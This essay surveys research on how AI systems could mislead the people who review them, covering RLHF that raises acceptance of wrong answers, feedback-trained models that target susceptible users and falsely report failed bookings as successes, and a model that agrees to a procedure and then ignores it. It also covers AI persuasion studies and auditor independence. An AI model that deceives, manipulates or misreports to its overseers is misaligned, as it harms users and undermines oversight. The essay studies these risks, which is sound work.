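A system can mislead its judges without any intention to deceive. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The claw moved at random at first, but ended up hovering between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. Because the researchers realised that the claw was empty, they could fix the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

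*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with users at the expense of truth. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had a similar fault.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

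In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short computer program.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on ratings of similar answers and once with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. A pilot study had shown that people checking programs relied on a few simple tests of their own.

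People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run the code. All earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Rise in answers people accepted (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
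|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Evaluators checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they had not become careless. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, making more errors after the model's training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being right instead, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

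They also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on these models. This is a reason to be wary of checking a steward's motives with tools that have only caught deliberately planted faults. A model that has simply learned to write convincing answers may have no hidden plan for such tools to detect.

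In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original paper's code. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They call their own evidence "not comprehensive", and say they are judging the effect of paid raters' ratings, which may differ from the effect of users' ratings.

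If they are right, the experiment shows what a badly built reward can do but little about ordinary approval training. It would still be evidence about people, because capable evaluators who were trying hard and had money at stake accepted 48% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, depending on the task. A society would have to be confident that nobody had made similar mistakes in training its steward. Outsiders found the problems in this experiment because the researchers had published their code.

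### Systems that singled out susceptible users

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped to show a more troubling effect of training on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users. The simulated users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or answers about politics.

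The models started out behaving well in nearly all of these conversations, but within a few rounds of training they were doing serious harm. In the booking conversations, for example, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and tended to give poor ratings when told about the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then varied the share of users in the emotional support conversations who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when these users were not described there as gullible.

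Spot checks could easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 30 random conversations has about a 55% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language didn't detect the problem either, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as before.

The researchers tried two safeguards. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying and began nudging people away from booking at all, which was harder to detect.

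Williams and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning, in which the models nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer who relied on a steward's explanations could likewise find only kind motives for decisions that hurt people, and be misled.

The researchers used simulated users set up to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often all of this would happen with real people. The researchers argue that a small susceptible minority can cause the problem. They also cited Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with human judges, but that evidence is weaker now that the training in that study is in dispute.

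A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. A steward could have access to its reviewers' names, earlier reports and worries, and could tailor its tactics to each one. Influencing one member of a panel of 50 would have little effect if the panel decided by majority vote, but a large one if that member wrote the report. This is another reason to keep reviewers' identities secret.

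### Favourable ratings of harmful conversations

In a 2026 study of real conversations with Claude, Sharma and others found that users gave favourable ratings to conversations in which their beliefs, values or actions came to fit reality less well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite this study in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, along with research in which people preferred flattering models to less flattering ones and trusted them more.

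A user's rating can't reliably reveal this kind of harm, because someone whose beliefs have become less accurate will use those beliefs to judge the conversation. People also usually rate a conversation before they have acted on the advice and seen what happens. The ratings don't show that approval training caused the harm in these conversations, which may also have comforted or helped some of those users. But a developer who trained on such ratings would be rewarding the harm too.

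Surveys of satisfaction with a steward would have the same weakness. Reviewers could reduce it by asking people again a year later, or by asking friends and relatives who had not taken the steward's advice. Neither would help much if the steward had influenced everyone in the same direction.

### Overseers who knew that the AI could be wrong

Reviewers may need only a warning and more time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that an AI was usually right but not always. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each had two possible answers, and most people would not have known which was right.

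In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned an AI and could change their answers. The AI's answers were right for three of the four. People were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after using the AI, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every answer it gave.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not make them significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. It is still encouraging, because human review is meant to catch the AI's errors, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it does that.

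Suppose an AI gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts them all is right 75% of the time but catches no errors. A second reviewer who rejects 15 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones is also right 75% of the time, but catches most of the errors. If a rejection only starts an inquiry, the second reviewer is much more useful, even though half of the rejections are mistaken.

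The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while the AI was right 75% of the time.

After doing their research, people became more confident, on average, in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. Offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's argument. A steward's report could earn undeserved trust in the same way. Reviewers might check 20 facts, find them all correct, and accept a conclusion that doesn't follow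 from them.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because online sources may also mislead people on the questions the AI got wrong. A separate group of ten did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored nearly 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. So good independent research was possible, but the group was too small to show whether people generally do better without the AI.

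These results are less hopeful than those of an earlier study, in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that study's data on factual questions and found that people who talked to the AI for longer were less likely to be right. They suspect that people had succeeded largely by giving their own answer when they knew something the AI didn't and accepting the AI's answer otherwise. That advantage will shrink as AI systems learn more general facts. Reviewers of a steward could keep some of that advantage if they had independent sources of information, because a villager may know what happened last week when no record of it exists.

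### When the text looks the same either way

More careful reading can't help if the necessary information is missing from the text. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI systems to follow a particular procedure, such as opening files one at a time, and compared their replies with logs of what they did. Under ordinary instructions, all six models in the main test failed to follow the procedure in every session. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to the procedure each time and then did something else.

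Shin also asked human raters to judge from the text alone whether a model had followed its instructions. They identified none of the 15 sessions in which it had. The test was small and run by a single researcher, with nine raters according to the abstract and ten according to the description of the released data. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Random guessing would normally have identified some of the 15 sessions, so the raters may have leaned towards suspecting every model.

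Shin also argues mathematically that no reader, human or AI, could detect the difference from the text alone, because a judgement based only on a text can't contain more information about events than the text does. This principle is sound, but it rules out detection only if the text contains no clue, and a real report might contain an inconsistency or an implausible date.

Reading the logs is only a partial remedy. The models followed instructions to keep a record for auditors 97% of the time, far more often than they followed instructions to read files. Similarly, a steward might keep excellent records of its consultations with residents while ignoring what they said. Reviewers would need to check what it did with the residents' comments as well as whether it held the meetings.

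### Tired overseers and what training learns from them

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that overseers' fatigue and training on human approval could make each other worse. An alert person reads an AI's plan closely and may reject it, while a tired one approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count approvals from both as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers are then less likely to read closely, which makes their approvals even worse as training data.

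A hypothetical example shows how little fatigue this might take. Suppose an AI has a flawed plan and can either describe the flaw openly or write a smooth summary. Alert reviewers approve 30% of the open descriptions and 25% of the smooth summaries, because vagueness makes them suspicious. Tired reviewers approve 50% of the open descriptions and 90% of the smooth summaries. If training follows the average approval rate, it favours the smooth summary once more than one review in nine comes from a tired person. An AI that could tell which reviewers were tired might win even more approval by reserving its smooth summaries for them, much as the models in the simulations reserved harmful encouragement for susceptible users.

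Mitchell and colleagues make this argument in a position paper, not an experimental study. They cite evidence for parts of it, including reports that people who repeatedly approve an AI's actions stop paying close attention, but they cite no study that follows the whole loop. To look for it, they suggest that an organisation could check whether an AI's style changes as its overseers tire, or plant known errors in the AI's reports and count how many the overseers catch. Planted errors are especially useful because someone knows the right answer in advance. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the monitoring measures instead of doing better reviews.

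People learned to treat search results with caution, but Mitchell and her co-authors give two reasons why adapting to AI may be harder. Judging a search result is much easier than following a long series of actions while an AI carries them out, and AI systems are improving quickly, which leaves people less time to adapt.

The argument applies more directly to officials who approve a steward's decisions all day than to a panel that reports once a year. But the panel may treat those officials' approvals as evidence that people have checked the decisions.

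### From short answers to a whole society

It's hard to know how far these experiments apply to a review of a steward. Three minutes with an argument is a poor test of what a panel could learn in a year of visiting homes, calling witnesses and returning to anything that seemed odd. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to doubt that time and sources are enough, but each participant worked alone and had seen the AI's answer first. Reviewers could record their own views of a town before reading the steward's report on it, a safeguard Mitchell and her co-authors recommend.

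Adding reviewers may not help if they simply take a majority vote. Suppose three people judge an answer independently. If each accepts 41% of wrong answers, as in the first row of the table above before training, the majority accepts about 37%. If each accepts 65%, the majority accepts about 72%, which is worse than one person alone. Discussion could do much better than a vote when one member can show the others the mistake, which is easier with a faulty program than with a claim that people no longer run their own lives.

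More capable AIs are harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and others (2024) in which an AI argued for the wrong answer half the time. People agreed more often with stronger AIs, so their judgements became less accurate. In Recchia and colleagues' own first experiment, many people who caught a mistake did so because the AI had contradicted itself. The researchers warn that a more consistent system might not reveal its mistakes this way.

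Poor feedback is already the weak point of expert judgement about a whole society. Feedback would also be much slower than in these experiments, where researchers could compare each judgement with a correct answer. Researchers could plant false records to test whether reviewers notice them, but nobody can run the same test by creating a gradual loss of self-direction in a society.

The rarity of such reviews offers some protection, because approval training depends on many ratings and a system would learn very little from one verdict a year on a whole society. The greater danger may come from what the steward learned earlier, when people rated thousands of short answers. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one kind of conversation often carried over to others. A steward could therefore already have a habit of telling people what they want to hear, and the annual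 reviewers would have to notice it.

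## Persuasion, narratives and changing standards of judgement

A steward could also try to change its reviewers' minds directly. Suppose a panel finds that the residents of a town no longer have any say in what gets built there. The steward might change the panel's belief about this one case by persuading it that the finding is false because the survey reached too few people. It might accept the finding but describe it as a stage in the town's recovery from a housing crisis, which would change the story through which the panel understands many cases. Or it might convince the panel that people never gained much from having a say, which would change the standard by which the panel calls an outcome good. A better survey could correct the false belief, but a changed standard is much harder to correct because no further facts about the town would count against it.

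### Changing beliefs by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on nearly 77,000 adults in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 percentage points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

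The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. This suggests that a steward might gain little from tailoring its tactics to each reviewer, although these models had only brief information about each person.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.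 The number of claims was the best predictor of persuasion. A steward could therefore persuade a panel by making many true statements.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on ten British policy questions, relative to a chat unrelated to politics.

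| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Tournament practice and four days' notice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
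| AI | Written instructions | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. AI still did better on every issue, and the researchers found no individual who convincingly beat it. In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

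AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. A review panel could impose similar limits on a steward, or ask for its case in a short written statement. That would reduce the steward's influence to roughly that of a skilled advocate, which is still considerable.

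Participants' sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. AI was more persuasive than humans by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among others, so knowledge gave only a little protection against this advantage.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. So a panel should avoid reaching its verdict the day after a long meeting with the steward. Waiting would help less if the panel consulted the steward every week, but these experiments did not test whether repeated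 conversations sustain the effect.

### Stories that arrive through writing and news

People who know that someone is arguing with them can look for weak points in the argument, but they have less reason to look when an AI is finishing their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

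Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Most participants noticed neither the assistant's bias nor its influence on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text, so reading the arguments can't explain the whole effect.

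*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People writing without help search their memories for something to say, whereas people with an assistant tend to evaluate and build on its suggestions. Without help, a reviewer describing a visit might begin with a remark by an old man at a bus stop. If the steward's assistant first suggested a sentence about shorter journey times, the reviewer might decide that it was true, improve the wording and leave out the old man's remark. The report would then give a different account of the town without containing a false statement.

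Witnesses may lose their own accounts in the same way. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI turned their input into a paragraph. The researchers then asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways. Even when the AI had only a score from 0 to 100 for how far the person agreed, and had to supply the reasons itself, people left most of its paragraphs unchanged. They may have been less careful with a survey than they would be with a complaint about their own lives. But if a panel received 500 letters written this way, the reasons they gave for people's discontent might be the AI's.

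News is another source of the stories that reviewers bring to a case. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the share of people across dozens of countries who get news from chatbots each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% called AI their main source. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and a little under half of them (4% of all respondents) said they often or always click through to the original report. A third of users also ask a chatbot whether other news sources are reliable.

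AI assistants' answers about the news have been unreliable. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a 2025 study, run with the BBC, in which journalists assessed more than 3,000 replies. They found a significant problem in 45% of the replies and a major inaccuracy in 20%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Broadcasters have a stake in how AI handles their work, and the assistants have changed since the study. The results were already somewhat better than in an earlier BBC test.

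More accurate answers could still rely on sources that aren't independent. In an audit that beSpacific also describes, Mowafak Allaham put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search services, and about 16% of the sources they cited appeared to be AI-generated. A reviewer who checked a steward's claim against three websites might be relying on text that the steward's own systems had written.

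### Culture without human authors

Kulveit and colleagues think influence of this kind could change a whole culture without anyone planning it. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. An idea that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to disappear with them, so cultures that survived had to keep people alive and reasonably productive. If AI systems make most of what people read and watch, and also do the work, ideas that are bad for people could spread without that check.

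Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, raises several objections in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if AI supplies most culture, people could still decide what to consume, as long as they own the wealth. People exploited by AI products would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who flourish. Davidson also thinks that a gradual decline would leave time to respond with AI's help, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-intentioned AI could itself be a grave mistake.

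The argument about copying is good when people can recognise who is flourishing. Most people can see that someone is ill or miserable. It is less clear how they would judge a neighbour who seems relaxed and cheerful but lets the steward choose her job, friends and opinions. If they have begun to value ease over independence, they may copy her. The objection therefore assumes that people's standards stay sound, which is part of what the argument about culture calls into question.

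Davidson also sketches a version of the argument that is harder to answer, which he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, people gradually come to prefer AIs that play down unwelcome risks, and adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing. They largely ignore careful studies showing that their AIs are worse guides to the truth, and when people who still want truthful AI warn them, they take the warning as an attack on their status. Reviewers who grew up in such a society would probably share many of its beliefs, and members of a panel chosen by lot would hold them about as often as the general population does.

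### When people come to want what they have

People can lower their standards without any persuasion. The philosopher Jon Elster analysed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the result an *adaptive preference*. The fox's wants shift to fit what he can get without his noticing, which differs from deliberately deciding to want less, as someone might when giving up an expensive hobby. One test is what people want when both options are available. If the fox could reach the grapes and still left them, his dislike would be more convincing.

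The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, carried out the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were a badly deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished Indian women with no reliable clean water who had felt no anger about their situation until a government programme showed them that life could be different. She argues that governments should secure certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and take part in political decisions, whether or not people ask for them. Some critics reply that this lets outsiders dismiss the judgement of poor people who have weighed their few options sensibly.

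A satisfaction survey 20 years after a handover would raise both worries. If 90% of people said they were content to leave local decisions to the steward, they might have learned from experience that it decides well, or they might have stopped wanting what they could no longer have. Applying Elster's test could mean keeping self-government available in some places and seeing who chooses it. This would be informative only if people could move there without losing their homes or incomes.

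Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI assume that what a person wants stays fixed. In the paper's model, a person's standards can change, including in response to the AI's actions. In the simplest example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The AI then has to satisfy either his original preference or his new one.

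The same structure applies if a steward takes over a town's local decisions for five years. People who are used to deciding for themselves would score each of those years at −10. After one year they get used to the steward and score each further year at +10. By either standard, they score a year of self-government at 0.

| Whose standards count | Score for the takeover | Score for leaving the town alone |
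|---|---|---|
| Those people hold in each year | +30 | 0 |
| Those they hold at the end | +50 | 0 |
| Those they held at the start | −50 | 0 |

A steward that learned from annual surveys would follow the top row. Its running total would be negative after one year, zero after two and positive from then on, so it would gain from a takeover if it looked at least three years ahead, even if it had no desire to change people's values. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual method of approval training is closest to the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

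Judging everything by the original standards has drawbacks too. A steward that had taken over in 1800 and kept to the standards of that time would have blocked much moral progress. Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

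They compare eight such rules, all of which have flaws. One would judge by the standards people would have developed if the AI had done nothing. They define influence similarly, as the difference between how a person's standards change and how they would have changed without the AI's actions. Nobody could observe how a whole society's standards would have changed without the AI. Another rule would let the AI act only if every standard that people might come to hold rates the result at least as highly as inaction. That rules out the takeover in the table, but it might also rule out nearly every other action.

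A strict rule is more useful to reviewers who only want to know which changes to investigate. They could judge each major change both by the standards people held before it and by current ones, and open an inquiry whenever the verdicts differ. They would need a record of what people wanted at the time of the handover and why, kept where the steward could not edit it.

Such an inquiry could not settle the matter by arithmetic. If the takeover were replaced with literacy lessons for adults, who resent them in the first year and value them afterwards, every number in the table could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind their example can make the influence seem welcome without changing the mathematics. Somebody has to decide whether people have learned something or been worn down, and that person's standards may have changed as well.

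### Where informing ends and manipulation begins

A steward would inevitably influence its reviewers, because it would know millions of facts and could mention only a few, and someone has to decide which comes first. *Manipulation* here means influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, though philosophers dispute exactly where it begins.

Suppose the steward gives a panel 37 true reasons for closing a town council. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone into faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. On that view, the steward does nothing wrong if it believes the closure is justified and the reasons support it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), writing about online manipulation, emphasize hidden influence, so it would matter whether the panel knew how the steward had chosen its reasons.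 Moti Gorin (2014) argues that people can manipulate others even with good reasons, if those reasons are not why they want the others to agree. On his view, the steward is manipulating the panel if it would have argued just as readily for keeping the council had that suited it better.

The AIs in the persuasion experiments were much like Gorin's manipulator, since they argued for whatever position the researchers assigned them. Participants could not have known this from the conversation, because a sincere AI might have made the same arguments. The panel has the same difficulty, since the difference between honest advice and manipulation may lie in the steward's motives or in the facts it left out.

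Telling reviewers about the influence would make it less hidden but might not weaken it. Warnings did not help the people who used biased writing assistants, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A panel could do more by finding out what the steward left out, but it would need other sources and enough time to use them.

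### Reassurance and concealment

Someone who trusts the steward could reply that persuasion is part of governing well. People sometimes fear a safe vaccine or cling to a harmful custom, and a steward that cared about them would try to change their minds. Bentham's Bulldog expects the best advice from AIs to be unpopular, and unpopular advice does little good unless somebody argues for it. The research Hackenburg and colleagues cite includes cases where AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, which most people would welcome, but also cases where it talked people into them.

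The reply may well be right about a good steward, but it doesn't help reviewers recognise one. Suppose 40 out of 100 residents of a valley say that a new dam is unsafe, and only ten still say so after talking to the steward. The steward has relieved 30 people of a needless fear if the dam is safe, but has stopped them from giving a valid warning if it isn't. Reviewers who arrive afterwards hear ten complaints either way.

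Engineers could inspect the dam. If the residents had complained instead that they no longer ran their own lives, nobody could check that by inspection, and their testimony would be most of the evidence. Reviewers would therefore want to record complaints before the steward answered them. They could also ask the steward to withhold its reassurance in a few randomly chosen places, then compare what people there say later with what people say elsewhere. If the steward is honest, this would leave some people frightened for longer than necessary.

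Reassurance can hide problems even when the steward doesn't intend it to. *Playing with the dials of belief* imagines a company that makes its AI assistants slightly more soothing in political conversations, meaning only to make people feel better. If the training data more often labelled anger about policing in some communities as abusive, the change could mute that anger more than, say, anger about taxes. Reviewers would then hear less about some grievances than others.

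### How much of this would happen outside an experiment

Laboratory effects may overstate all of these dangers. People in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part for money, and they gave the AI several minutes of attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations outside an experiment. They also note that how often people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is, and that an AI might do worse against friends or doctors whom people already trust. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports no rise in people getting news from chatbots in Britain or the United States. Someone might talk to an AI for ten minutes, then hear the opposite view from her sister and read a hostile newspaper, and her opinion may end up roughly where it began.

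These are good reasons to doubt that a few conversations would transform public opinion, but they apply less well to a panel reviewing a steward. Its members would have to pay attention as part of their job, and they might consult the steward for months. But they would know that it had an interest in the outcome, which should make them more careful than the experiments' participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Whether this extra care would protect them enough is unknown, since the experiments did not include professional reviewers.

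Rival sources would protect the panel only if they had information of their own. A newspaper with reporters in the valley could tell the panel about the 30 people who had stopped complaining, but one that took its facts from the steward's archives would probably repeat the steward's account, even if its editors criticised the steward every day.

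## Outside evaluators and the conditions of their independence

An auditor or inspector can be independent in one way and dependent in another, like a newspaper that takes its facts from the steward's archives. The clearest experiment on how to fix this took place among factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat auditors

Some industrial plants in Gujarat must hire an outside firm to audit their pollution. A plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of the eligible plants in two industrial regions and compared them with the rest over two years. According to 3ie, which funds studies of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants were in the new system.

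The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random. A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of the plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The plants cut their pollution in response.

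The experiment can't show which change produced the results, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The bonus came later, but by then auditors had also had a year to get used to the back-checks, so even its effect is hard to isolate.

The parts of the package probably had different effects. A flat fee from a central pool removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, but he could still invent a figure without taking the measurement. Back-checks give him a reason to take it. Central payment might also achieve little if plants could still choose lenient auditors. A government that copied only one part of the package might therefore get much less than the full benefit.

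### Six ways to depend on the people under review

Payment and choice of reviewer are separate sources of pressure. An evaluator who works for free may still soften a report because it wants the company to invite it back. The pressure from payment depends on who can stop it, so money from the company under review does less harm if the company can't withhold it after a bad report.

Even a well-paid, freely chosen reviewer can fail for lack of access. The SS did not pay Maurice Rossel, but it decided which streets of Theresienstadt he walked down and who answered his questions. Hosts can also prepare for a visit if they know when it will happen, and if they can end it, they may do so just as the reviewer starts to understand the place. A reviewer who sees everything but can't publish may, like Peng Dehuai, have good information that changes nothing.

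The sixth kind of dependence is on tools. A reviewer who borrows a factory's own pollution meter has to trust that the factory hasn't adjusted it. This worry used to be fairly narrow and technical, but it is much broader when reviewers use AI systems to read documents, search records and draft conclusions.

Outside evaluators may have little choice but to use AI agents in their analysis. The investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" because there was so much material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Chen,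 Rabanser and colleagues conclude in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools themselves need evaluation.

Suppose a steward's offices produce 100,000 records, 50 of which show serious misconduct, and reviewers have time to read 500. If they choose the 500 at random, there is about a 78% chance that they see none of the 50. A good AI assistant could rank all 50 first, so it would be foolish not to use one. But if the assistant ranks records too low when they contain a certain excuse, and 40 of the 50 contain it, the reviewers will find only the other ten and conclude that misconduct is rare.

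This kind of dependence may be the most dangerous because reviewers can't easily see it. They can warn readers about who pays them, which interviews the host refused and which paragraphs it deleted, but not about 40 records their assistant never showed them. The fault also affects everything else they do, since better access only gives the same assistant more records to misread.

The assistant could miss misconduct even if nobody tampers with it, because similar training could give it the same blind spots as the steward. Reviewers could run a second assistant from another developer, read some records themselves, and plant known cases to see whether the assistant finds them. Planted cases only test for kinds of misconduct that someone has thought of.

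### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Joe Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that efforts to put evaluators inside AI companies borrow from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own *resident inspectors* at every operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

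Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the commission's budget, but an owner can't choose its inspectors or cut their pay after a bad report. The commission also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, because inspectors who work somewhere for years may come to share the assumptions of the people there. These inspectors have about as much independence in payment, selection, access and timing as anyone inspecting from inside someone else's building could have.

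Outside inspectors can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the plant run for several weeks past the date by which it had first wanted the lid area inspected. Its inspector general later concluded that the commission had done so in large part to spare the owner financial harm.

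### The September pledges

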